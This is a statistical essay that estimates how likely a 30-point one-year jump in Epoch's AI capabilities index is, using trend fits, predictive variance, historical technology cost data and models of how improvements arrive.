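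METR's measurements aren't enough to determine the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results, fits four curves to the growth of ability: a straight line (which means exponential growth in time horizons), two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, and reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028 on average. A quadratic curve reaches that horizon in November 2027, and the levelling curve almost never reaches it. The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the initial assumptions about that date.

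For a forecast of only one year, though, the shape of the curve matters less than its current slope. With a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then doubles 3.1 times in the first year, 4.6 in the second and 9.5 in the third, and becomes infinite during the fourth. A forecaster can therefore assume the wrong curve and still be nearly right about the average number of doublings over the next twelve months, whereas using the trend since 2024 instead of the trend since 2019 raises that average from 1.9 to 4.1.

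*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) makes the case for a slowdown. It fits METR's results for 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, falls on 6 June 2025, so by this fit the slowdown had already begun when the note was published.

The result depends heavily on fitting time horizons directly instead of their logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts 2 hours for a model whose horizon is 4 hours, and 2 seconds for one whose horizon is 4 seconds. The two errors are equal on a log scale, but in squared seconds the first is about 13 million times as large. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve, and the early exponential growth hardly affects it.

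A sigmoid also reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to that value, its ceiling can be no higher than about four and a half hours. In January METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but that model was not among the 15. The 12-hour result that Cotra discussed in March was clearer evidence against that ceiling, because even the bottom of its interval was 5.3 hours.

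The note's second model has held up better as an idea. It treats a reasoning model's time horizon *h* as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big)$$

Here *d* is the release date, *b* and *r* are separate sigmoids for base and reasoning ability, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that a product of several sigmoids with staggered midpoints keeps growing roughly exponentially, though at a declining rate, until the last one levels off. Steady exponential progress could therefore come from a series of techniques that each stop producing gains, and it would end if no new ones were found. Hilton likewise thinks reasoning gave a temporary boost, but he expects growth to return to its older exponential rate, while in this model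 ability levels off completely.

The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning, and the model's forecast diverges from METR's exponential in about July 2026. The ECI record of November 2026 shows no sign of a plateau, though ECI is a different measure and a few months is a short test. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and present their curves only as an alternative. They acknowledge that they judged the fit on the same data they used to estimate the curves, which favours models with more parameters.

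### How long a trend can be expected to last

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* discusses the sigmoid forecast and others that predicted a levelling-off too early. For example, United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out in countries where they kept falling. Every exponential trend ends eventually, but that is no reason to expect it to end now.

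For people who have no idea what drives a trend, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. The calculation assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. If a trend has lasted $t_0$ years, it will end within the next *t* years only if more than $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of its life has already passed, and the chance of that is

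$$1-\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and within one year it is 12.5%. He offers this method as a default for people who reject detailed models of data centres, algorithms and investment, but he prefers such models when they are good.

The rule can't show whether the trend has already changed, because it requires the trend's starting date. If the current trend began with the bend of April 2024, it was about 2.6 years old in November 2026, and it has a 28% chance of ending within one year and a 43% chance of ending within two. The trend can also end by slowing down, so only part of each probability adds to the chance of a fast year.

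To estimate the chance of a 30-point year, it is probably best to use the ECI's trend since 2024, about 14 to 16 points a year, and to measure volatility around that trend alone. The slower years before 2024 still help in estimating how often the trend breaks, but the gap between their pace and today's should not also count as volatility. Even another upward break might not produce a 30-point gain. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year halfway through the twelve months, the index would gain only 21 points. Reaching 30 would take an earlier or larger break, or one that came with a sudden jump, as the arrival of reasoning models did.

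## Estimating mean and variance and computing a first probability

To compute a first probability, a forecaster writes down the record ECI score on the same date in several successive years and subtracts each score from the next. The forecaster uses the mean and standard deviation of these gains to calculate the chance of a gain of at least 30 points, as with the invented index.

The years must not overlap. Measuring a twelve-month gain at the end of every month would give many more numbers, but neighbouring gains would share eleven of their twelve months. Treating them as separate observations would make the estimates look much more reliable than they are.

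### Three years of record scores

Epoch AI has published a table of record-setting models, all scored in one edition of the index, with data up to 1 September 2026. GPT-4 set the record at 126.2 in March 2023, and a year later the record was only 0.3 points higher. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

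If each year ends on 31 March, the gains for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are 0.3, 18.1 and 13.9 points. Their mean is 10.8 and their variance is 87, so the standard deviation, or volatility, is 9.3 points. A gain of 30 points is then 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a gain at least that large is 1.9% under a normal curve.

If each year ends on 30 September instead, the gains are 10.5, 13.4 and 16.0. The mean rises to 13.3 and the volatility drops to 2.8. A gain of 30 is now six standard deviations above the mean, with a probability of about one in a billion. Both calculations use the same index over nearly the same period, but their years end on different dates.

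The last September score comes from a later edition of the index, because GPT-6 Astra came out just after the table's data end. The gain of 16.0 uses Astra's score of 166 from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two editions differ by about a point on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162 in Lee and 161.1 in the table. By November, Astra's score had risen to 169. Using that score makes the last gain 19, the volatility 4.3, and the probability of a 30-point year one in 7,000, which is more than a hundred thousand times the probability with a score of 166.

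No one should believe a probability that moves so much. The normal calculation ignores the uncertainty in the estimated mean and volatility.

### Deriving the predictive variance

The predictive distribution includes that uncertainty, and its variance follows from the random walk in a few steps. Suppose the true trend is $\mu$, the shocks have volatility $K$, and the forecaster has *m* past gains. The level after $\tau$ more years will be

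$$y_{t+\tau}=y_t+\mu\tau+\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}n_{t+i}$$

The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$, so the forecast uses the average past gain $\hat\mu$ and no shocks, which makes it $y_t+\hat\mu\tau$. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

$$\mathcal{E}=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}n_{t+i}$$

The sum contains $\tau$ independent shocks, each with variance $K^2$, so its variance is $K^2\tau$. The average of *m* gains has variance $K^2/m$. The forecast applies any mistake in that average $\tau$ times over, which multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. The two parts of the error are independent because one comes from past shocks and the other from future ones, so their variances add:

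$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E})=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With three past gains and a forecast one year ahead, the bracket is 1 + 1/3. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

The average gain also depends on only two scores, because adding up successive gains cancels every score in between. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is therefore the last score minus the first, divided by the number of years. For the March years, the two scores are those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released in March 2026. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were at either end of that interval, the estimated trend would shift by 1 to 2 points a year.

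Because the volatility is also an estimate, the Student *t* distribution replaces the normal curve. For three gains, which leave two degrees of freedom, the probability has a simple formula. The forecaster first computes

$$t=\frac{30-\hat\mu}{\hat K\sqrt{4/3}}$$

and then the chance of a gain of at least 30 points:

$$P=\frac12\left(1-\frac{t}{\sqrt{2+t^2}}\right)$$

For the March years, *t* is 19.2 divided by 10.7, or 1.79, and the probability is 11%. The table gives the same calculation for several closing dates. The November row uses the record of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Epoch either rounded this up to 174 or scored the model slightly differently.

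| Years ending | Gains in three successive years | Mean | Volatility | Normal curve | Student *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 0.3, 18.1, 13.9 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 1.9% | 11% |
| 31 August | 3.8, 20.0, 12.5 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 30 September, Astra at 166 | 10.5, 13.4, 16.0 | 13.3 | 2.8 | one in a billion | 1.7% |
| 30 September, Astra at 169 | 10.5, 13.4, 19.0 | 14.3 | 4.3 | one in 7,000 | 4.4% |
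| 11 November | 10.5, 13.7, 23.1 | 15.7 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 10% |

The Student *t* probabilities still differ by a factor of six, but they are at least roughly comparable. Revising Astra's score now changes the probability from 1.7% to 4.4%.

Uncertainty about the trend also raises the probability of a long fast period. On the March figures, if the mean and volatility are treated as exact, a gain of 60 points in two years has a probability of 0.2%, about a tenth of the 1.9% for a gain of 30 points in one year. The predictive distribution gives 7.6% for the two-year gain, not far below the 11% for the one-year gain, because a true trend well above the estimate would raise the expected gain in both years.

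### What distorts the estimated volatility

With three gains and normal shocks, the estimated volatility is below the true one 63% of the time. The estimate of 2.8 from the September years gives a 90% interval of 1.6 to 12 for the true volatility, so it does not clearly conflict with the 9.3 from the March years. With so few years, the normal curve's tail is too thin, and the Student *t* distribution corrects for this. More reliable history would help, but Epoch AI, which has extended its data back to December 2021, warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

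Measurement error has the opposite effect, making true ability look more volatile than it is. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. If the scores at the start and end of a year each had an independent error of that size, the errors would add about 8 to the variance of the measured gain. That is about as much as the whole variance of the September gains, 7.7, but it hardly matters for the March gains, whose variance is 87.

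The errors are probably not independent. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so a misjudged benchmark can move several recent models' scores in the same direction. Part of the error then cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from another. Epoch has also changed how it measures the uncertainty. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the new estimates as better justified. In another Epoch AI table, the interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 158.2 to 169.2. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 0.3 points higher, so Claude Fable 5 does not hold the record.

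A one-year forecast should include measurement error because the event concerns the published score. Over several years, though, this error should not accumulate the way real shocks do, because it doesn't last. A score that is 2 points too high adds 2 points to this year's gain and subtracts 2 points from next year's, once later models receive accurate scores.

Records also come in clusters, which can fall just before or just after the closing date. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the record jumped by 6.6 points in a day. If years end on 31 August, that jump belongs to the second year, which gains 20 points after a year of 3.8. If they end on 30 September, it belongs to the first year, and the gains look almost regular. Clustering usually exaggerates volatility by moving points from one year to the next, but in the September sample it happens to reduce it. September is the exception,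 since the volatility is between 7.3 and 9.3 for years ending on the last day of any month from March to August.

Clusters may matter less in future because developers now set records often. GPT-4 held the lead for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model has since changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. When a year's progress comes in many small steps instead of two large ones, the measured total depends less on the exact date the year ends.

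Within one edition of the index, a record can only rise, but a normal curve with the March mean and volatility gives a 12% chance that it will fall next year. A gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero, must put more probability far above the mean to keep the same mean and volatility. This raises the chance of a 30-point year from 1.9% to 4.5%. Keeping only the highest score also favours models whose errors happened to be positive. If more companies compete for the record, the highest score will contain more luck, which makes the trend look slightly steeper.

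If shocks are correlated, the estimated tail will be too thin. When fast years tend to follow fast years, three neighbouring gains will resemble each other more than three independent ones would, so the volatility estimated from them will be too low. The shocks also cancel less often, so they add up faster over longer periods. Three AI gains are far too few to measure this correlation, but data on older technologies can give some idea of its size.

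### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested whether this method gives accurate probabilities by applying it to past data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The technologies include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. Most of the records are short, often covering only 15 or 20 years.

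For each technology, they picked a past year and used only the previous six years of costs, which give five yearly changes. They estimated the trend and volatility from those changes, then forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total. They then divided each forecast error by the estimated volatility so that they could pool errors from different technologies, such as hard drives and milk.

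With five past changes, the formula predicts that squared errors grow in proportion to $\tau+\tau^2/5$. This rises from 1.2 at one year to 100 at twenty years, so the typical error should become about nine times as large. If the forecasters had known the true trends, it would have become only about four and a half times as large. The errors in the test grew at about the rate the formula predicts.

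But they were too big at every distance. The average squared error was about twice what the formula gives for independent shocks, and simulations of 53 artificial technologies with independent shocks almost never produced errors as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $v_t$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the share of last year's shock that repeats this year. With $\theta=0$ this is the ordinary random walk. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well across the whole 20-year range, and implies a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring years' changes. When they estimated $\theta$ from the individual records and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. They admit that $\theta$ is hard to estimate from such short records, and it presumably varies between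 technologies.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much the correction can matter. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15. Over the 17 years from 2013 to 2030, the expected fall in the logarithm is therefore 1.7. If shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.76, and the chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is 1.3%. With $\theta=0.63$, the standard deviation is 1.03 and the chance is 5%, which is the figure they report.

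For a one-year forecast the correction is smaller, and most of it concerns the volatility estimate. If neighbouring gains have a correlation of 0.45, the variance estimated from three of them averages only 70% of the true variance. Allowing for this, and for the correlation between next year's shock and the past ones, raises the estimate from 1.7% to about 2.3% for the September years and from 11% to about 13% for the March years. This correction may still be too small, because in the test the errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than the corrected model predicted, though the one-year errors were on the edge of what chance could explain.

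The correlation may not carry over to AI. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging can itself make neighbouring changes look alike. The ECI record on a given date is not an average, so part of the 0.45 correlation may not apply to it. The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out.

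The test also gives a reason to keep at least some weight on the slow year before April 2024, despite the advice to measure volatility only since the 2024 break. Errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond used more past changes for each forecast, up to 16, the most they could test widely. Some of their technologies had clear breaks in trend, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to make old data harmful. This reason is weaker for the ECI than for costs, because a doubling of pace distorts the average much more in a three-year record than in a 20-year one.

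### What to expect after a fast year

If AI progress follows a random walk, we should expect an ordinary gain after a lucky year, starting from the new, higher level. A large advance therefore brings all distant milestones closer. If progress instead varies around a fixed trend, we should expect the surprise to fade, so the expected dates of distant milestones don't change.

After the record of November 2026, a fixed trend and a random walk give different forecasts. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table rises by 14.2 points a year, and all 13 are within 2.2 points of it. Extended to 11 November 2026, the line reaches 168, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4. If the trend is fixed, the expected record a year later is 182, a gain of only 9 points. Under the random walk, the expected gain is still 14 points, which would bring the record to about 188.

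If shocks are correlated, a fast year makes another one more likely. The record rose by 23 points in the year to 11 November, 9 more than the trend of 14 points a year. With a correlation of 0.45, this adds about 4 points to the next year's expected gain, raising it to 18. If the outcome is normally distributed around each forecast with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance of gaining at least 30 points in the next year is 0.4% on the fixed trend, 2.3% on the random walk and 6.7% with correlated shocks.

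Farmer and Lafond's results favour the last two. If progress followed a fixed trend with known parameters, forecasts for distant years would be as accurate as forecasts for next year. Instead, their forecast errors grew with distance, roughly as they would if shocks accumulated. Their records were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so the evidence comes from forecasting performance. An unpublished comparison of advances in AI and other technologies also found that a large advance had no effect on the later rate of progress, but the data were limited and the analysis was not rigorous.

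A less optimistic possibility is that researchers draw their advances from a limited stock. Finding several in one year would leave fewer for the next, so progress after a fast year would be slower than the old trend. This might describe a technique that is close to exhausted, but it seems a poor description of a period in which the pace has recently doubled.

The ECI should still fall back a little after a surprising record, because part of the surprise is error. Astra's score rose by 3 points between editions, and Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from the later edition, so perhaps half of Fable's lead over the line comes from a change in the scale. A forecaster who compares Fable's score with the old line would mistake that change for progress. If both scores came from the same edition, only the rest of the lead could count as a lasting shock.

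### A first probability of about 5%

The higher probabilities in the table, around 10%, are partly due to the 2024 break. The March and August samples include most of GPT-4's long lead, when the record barely moved. That year inflates the volatility, although it also lowers the estimated trend.

Dropping it helps less than one might hope. The two remaining March years have gains of 18.1 and 13.9 points, with a mean of 16.0 and a volatility of 3.0. Because two observations are consistent with almost any volatility, the *t* distribution, now with only one degree of freedom, still gives an 8% chance of a 30-point year.

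A forecaster can get more observations from the same period by measuring gains every six months. Between the end of September 2024 and the end of September 2026, with Astra's score at 166, the half-yearly gains were 8.0, 5.4, 8.6 and 7.5 points. A year is now two steps, and the probability of a 30-point gain over the next year falls to 0.4%. But if the half-years end on 11 May and 11 November, the gains are 10.4, 3.2, 11.4 and 11.7 points, and the probability is almost 10%. Choosing November because a record has just been set exaggerates the pace, and the change of edition exaggerates it further. Lowering the last score by 3 points reduces the probability to 6.5%.

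Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gives a comparison that doesn't depend on these choices. In March 2026 its traders gave a 7% chance to a score of at least 185, 30 points above the record at the end of 2025. Their median was about 172, and the record had reached 174 by November. This is only one question about one year, few people bet on it, and the traders had already seen the first records of 2026, but it suggests that a single-digit percentage is plausible.

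A reasonable first probability for a 30-point year is about 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 11%. The lower end assumes that the regular progress of the two years to September 2026 is typical, which Claude Fable 5.2 has made harder to believe. The upper end assumes that a standstill like the one in 2023 could easily happen again. The 5% is a judgement between the two. It also assumes that shocks are roughly normal and that AI's own contribution to research will not change the trend during the year.

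## When one parameter sets both average progress and its variability

When one parameter sets both the average pace of progress and its variability, it can be a reason to raise the probability of a jump only if the forecaster learns something new about it. If the forecaster estimated the parameter from the mean and variance of past gains, the original probability already reflects it.

The simplest model of this kind treats progress as a series of separate improvements, such as better training methods. They arrive at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year (the arrival rate), and each adds the same *s* points to the index (the step size). To find the mean and variance, cut the year into very many short intervals, each with a tiny chance *p* of containing one improvement and practically no chance of containing two. The number of improvements in one interval has mean *p* and variance *p*(1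 − *p*), which is almost exactly *p*. If the intervals are independent, their means and variances add up over the year, and both totals equal $\lambda$. The year's count *N* then follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(N=n)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}$$

The index gains *sN* points, so

$$\text{mean}=\lambda s,\qquad \text{variance}=\lambda s^2,\qquad \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

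A higher arrival rate raises both the mean and the variance of progress, but it lowers the standard deviation relative to the mean. The standard deviation is 58% of the mean gain with 3 improvements a year and 26% with 15.

A forecaster can also calculate the step size and arrival rate from the mean and variance of the gains. The variance divided by the mean gives the step size, and the square of the mean divided by the variance gives the arrival rate. Annual gains with a mean of 15 points and a variance of 75 imply 5-point steps arriving 3 times a year. A variance of 15 with the same mean implies 1-point steps arriving 15 times a year.

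These estimates are almost useless for AI at present. The ECI gains for years ending in March imply 8-point steps arriving 1.3 times a year, while those for years ending in September imply 0.6-point steps arriving 23 times a year. Even the September gains alone are consistent with steps of anywhere from 0.2 to 11 points, because three gains are too few to estimate the volatility precisely.

Real improvements also differ in size. *AI for AI* (2026), a study of electricity supply, uses a more general version of the model, a compound Poisson process, for new data centres that each add a different amount to demand. If *Y* is the random size of a step, the variance divided by the mean becomes

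$$\frac{E[Y^2]}{E[Y]}$$

which is larger than the average step because big steps count for more. A variance of 75 around a mean of 15 could therefore come from 6 improvements a year that average only 2.5 points, if their sizes follow an exponential distribution (many small steps and a few large ones).

### How the arrival rate and step size change the tail

If progress averages 15 points a year, gaining at least 30 points in one year takes at least twice the usual number of improvements. If each improvement adds 1 point, the year needs at least 30 improvements instead of the usual 15, and the chance of that is 0.04%. If each adds 5 points, it needs at least 6 instead of 3, and the chance is 8.4%, about 200 times higher for the same average pace.

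Suppose research speeds up and the arrival rate rises by a third, taking the average gain from 15 to 20 points. The chance of a 30-point year rises to 2.2% with 1-point steps and to 21% with 5-point steps. Most of this increase would happen even if the variance stayed the same. On a normal curve with the mean and variance of the 5-point case, moving only the mean from 15 to 20 raises the chance from 4% to 12%. The wider spread that comes with a higher arrival rate adds another 4 percentage points.

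The result also depends on whether the threshold rises with the average. If the threshold is set at twice the new average, or 40 points, the chance of a doubling with 5-point steps falls from 8.4% to 5.1%, because more frequent improvements make a doubling less likely by luck. The table compares several changes to the 5-point case.

| Change | Improvements a year | Points each | Average gain | Chance of at least 30 points | Chance of at least twice the average |
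|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 15 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| More improvements of the same size | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21% | 5.1% |
| More improvements, same average gain | 4 | 3.75 | 15 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Larger improvements, same number | 3 | 6.67 | 20 | 18% | 8.4% |
| Fewer, larger improvements, same average gain | 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 14% | 14% |

If AI research now produces more breakthroughs of the same size, a jump is more likely, as in the second row. But if the data have already fixed the average gain at 15 points, a higher arrival rate must mean smaller steps, so the third row applies and a jump is less likely. Larger steps at a constant arrival rate make a 30-point year more likely but don't change the chance of a year with twice the average gain, which still takes 6 improvements instead of 3.

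With so few steps, a small change in how the event is defined can change its probability a lot. If the event requires *more than* 30 points, at least seven 5-point steps must arrive, and the chance drops from 8.4% to 3.4%. A gamma process, which is a continuous version of the model, avoids this problem. The index rises through infinitely many tiny steps and occasional larger ones, and each year's gain follows the gamma distribution that the previous section applied to the March gains. Its mean and variance are still $\lambda s$ and $\lambda s^2$, although $\lambda$ no longer counts separate improvements. For a mean of 15 and a variance of 75, it gives a 6.2% chance of a 30-point year, while the model with 6 exponentially distributed steps a year gives 6.0%. Once the mean and variance are fixed, assumptions about how improvements arrive affect the chance of an unusually large gain only through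 the shape of the distribution.

### When the arrival rate is uncertain

Uncertainty about the arrival rate raises the estimated probability of a jump, even if the expected rate stays the same. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 improvements a year, each worth 5 points. The chance of gaining at least 30 points in a year is 0.4% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one, so the overall chance is 15%. If the rate were known to be 3, the chance would be 8.4%. The uncertain case has a higher chance because raising the rate from 3 to 4.5 increases the chance much more than lowering it to 1.5 reduces it.

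A smoother way to express this uncertainty is a gamma distribution for the rate itself, with mean *m* and a shape parameter *a* that is larger when the forecaster is more certain. The number of improvements then has variance

$$m+\frac{m^2}{a}$$

If advances follow a Poisson distribution with a known rate, the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. If the rate is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, the variance is the mean plus the mean squared divided by the gamma distribution's shape parameter. The first term comes from chance within a single year, and the second comes from uncertainty about the rate. With a mean of 3 advances a year, each worth 5 points, and a shape of 3, uncertainty about the rate doubles the variance from 3 to 6 and raises the chance of gaining at least 30 points in a year from 8.4% to 14%.

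A forecaster should make this adjustment if the arrival rate is constant but unknown, because the spread of past gains doesn't include that uncertainty. If the rate instead changes at random each year, the spread already includes those changes. The Student *t* distribution in the previous section also allows for an uncertain trend, so applying the adjustment to its result would count part of the uncertainty twice.

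### Conditions for raising the probability

The argument from a shared parameter works only if whatever raises the average also widens the spread. Suppose half of the 15-point annual average comes smoothly from added computing power, and the other half comes from 5-point breakthroughs that arrive an average of 1.5 times a year. The chance of gaining at least 30 points in a year is 1.9%. If extra spending on computers then raises the smooth part by 5 points, the chance becomes 6.6%. A forecaster who sees the average rise to 20 and wrongly attributes the rise to more frequent breakthroughs would estimate 11%.

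The variance must also come from progress itself rather than measurement error. Suppose true capability rises by exactly 15 points every year, but each published score has a standard error of 2 points. The measured gains have a variance of 8, and the formulas give 28 improvements a year of about half a point each, although nothing about the progress is random. If the pace rises to 20 points a year, the model predicts that the variance will rise to 10.7, but it stays at 8. On a normal curve, this error raises the estimated chance of a measured gain of at least 30 points from 0.02% to 0.11%.

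Counting evidence only once is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice. The forecaster who is unsure of the arrival rate gives a 14% chance of a 30-point year. The index then gains 30 points, which means 6 improvements arrived. By Bayes' rule, the expected arrival rate rises from 3 to 4.5, and the chance of another such year rises to 31%. That increase is large and legitimate. But if the forecaster later reasons that the gain also shows AI research has become more productive, and updates on the same year again, the chance rises to 38% with no new evidence.

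Finally, the step size has to stay the same. If improvements become more frequent but smaller, a 30-point year can become less likely, as in the third row of the table. Steps may also grow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a finding that some algorithmic innovations have larger effects when developers train models with more computing power. Such an innovation might add little when researchers first test it but several points in a much larger model. The report adds that developers may need to adapt new algorithms to their hardware and software before they benefit, so a step on the index can come later than the discovery behind it.

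The sizes of individual ECI records provide some evidence that is missing from the yearly totals. The Decoder counts 17 changes of lead since GPT-4 lost it, which works out to roughly 2 to 3 points per change. If each record counts as one improvement, and steps of 2.5 points arrive 6 times a year on average, the chance of gaining at least 30 points in a year is 2.0%. That is probably too low because it assumes equal steps, and o1-mini alone added 6.6 points. The estimate also treats each release as one improvement, although a developer may have combined dozens.

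The link between average progress and its variability is not enough reason to raise the first probability of about 5%, because none of this gives a reliable new estimate of the arrival rate. Evidence from outside the record of scores could justify raising it, such as a change in how many people or machines work on the problem, combined with some estimate of how much that change affects the arrival rate.

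### Whether improvements arrive independently

The Poisson model assumes that a recent improvement makes the next one neither more nor less likely. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tested this assumption on 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, including protein structure determination, data science contests and Formula 1 racing. The AI data cover 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks. For each task, Yin and Wang ordered all the attempts and marked those that set a new record.

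In every field, records came in bursts separated by long periods with none. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait tended to be. In a Poisson process, the variance of the number of records equals the mean. Yin and Wang found that the variance instead grew roughly with the square of the mean, so the number of records was about as unpredictable, relative to its mean, for tasks with many expected records as for tasks with few.

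If AI progress as a whole behaves this way, relative variability does not fall as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. A higher arrival rate would raise the chance of a 30-point year by more than the Poisson model implies. It would also leave the chance of doubling the average about the same, instead of lowering it from 8.4% to 5.1%.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain at least part of the pattern. If each task had its own constant arrival rate, and some tasks were much easier than others, pooling them would give a variance with a squared term, as in the formula for an uncertain rate. A long wait would also predict another long wait, because the task was probably hard. A forecaster who follows one index over time is uncertain about its rate, but progress on that index doesn't necessarily come in bursts. The study also measures time in attempts, and the number of attempts per year can change.

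Yin and Wang's own explanation is a model with two kinds of attempt. With some probability, a researcher redesigns every component of a solution. Otherwise, the researcher tries to improve one component of the best existing solution, moving on to another component after each success. Each success therefore opens up new opportunities, so successes come in bursts. After *n* attempts, the number of records has a mean roughly proportional to *n*/ln *n* and a variance roughly proportional to *n*²/(ln *n*)³. The standard deviation relative to the mean therefore falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 reduces it by a factor of 1.4, whereas in a Poisson process with a constant chance of success per attempt it would fall by a factor of 10.

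This model also has a single adjustable parameter, the share of attempts that start afresh, but changing it barely affects the growth of either the average or the variance. Both depend mainly on the number of attempts. Changing a model's only parameter therefore does not necessarily make jumps more likely.

The contest data also contain outside evidence that could justify a higher arrival rate. In a series of programming competitions, later contests hid everyone's solutions for the first two days and then published them. Phases with published solutions produced about 2.3 times as many records as phases of the same length with hidden solutions. If AI developers began sharing their best methods, a forecaster would have some reason to expect more frequent improvements even before any appeared in the scores. However, the factor of 2.3 comes from 19 programming contests and may not apply to AI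 laboratories.

### What other technologies show

Across the 53 improving technologies of Farmer and Lafond, the fitted line that relates volatility to pace is

$$K = 0.02 + 0.76\,g$$

where *K* is the yearly volatility of the logarithm of cost and *g* is how fast that logarithm falls per year. The slope's standard error is only 0.04.

Farmer and Lafond's second fit, on logarithmic scales, helps identify what differs between technologies. If all technologies took steps of the same size and differed only in how often they took them, volatility would grow with the square root of the improvement rate, an exponent of 0.5. If they took steps equally often but of different sizes, volatility would be proportional to the improvement rate, an exponent of 1. The estimated exponent is 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06, so neither explanation is enough on its own. If step frequency and step size vary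 independently across technologies, an exponent of 0.72 means step frequency accounts for a little over half of the variation in improvement rates.

But some of the relationship may come from how the technologies were selected. Farmer and Lafond kept American milk but dropped American corn. Corn's cost fell just as fast, but its volatility was 0.17, nearly five times what the line predicts, so the improvement was not statistically significant. Dropping slow, erratic technologies like corn makes slow technologies look steadier than they are.

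Selection cannot explain why the sample has no fast, steady technologies, because those would pass the test easily. But only five technologies in the sample improved faster than 0.12 a year (transistors, memory chips, hard disk drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), and these largely determine the straight-line fit. The choice of units could also produce part of the pattern. If one technology's index is the square of another's, as an area is the square of a length, its logarithm has twice the trend and twice the volatility, even though improvements arrive in the same way.

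Even if technologies that improve faster also vary more, that wouldn't show that a single technology becomes more variable when it speeds up. The limited evidence for AI suggests the opposite. The ECI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, yet the record-setting reasoning models have stayed within 2.2 points of a straight line, whereas the slower period before them included a year with almost no gain. A higher arrival rate would explain why progress became steadier relative to its average, but it should also have increased the absolute spread. One change of pace, at a time when developers also began releasing models more often, isn't enough to reject the link, but it doesn't support raising the volatility just because the trend has risen.

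### Robin Hanson on the lumpiness of innovation

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that innovation comes mostly in small steps. His main concern was whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the others. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says this would require AI progress to be unusually lumpy, arriving in fewer, larger advances than progress elsewhere. Researchers have found that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and Hanson saw no sign that AI was different.

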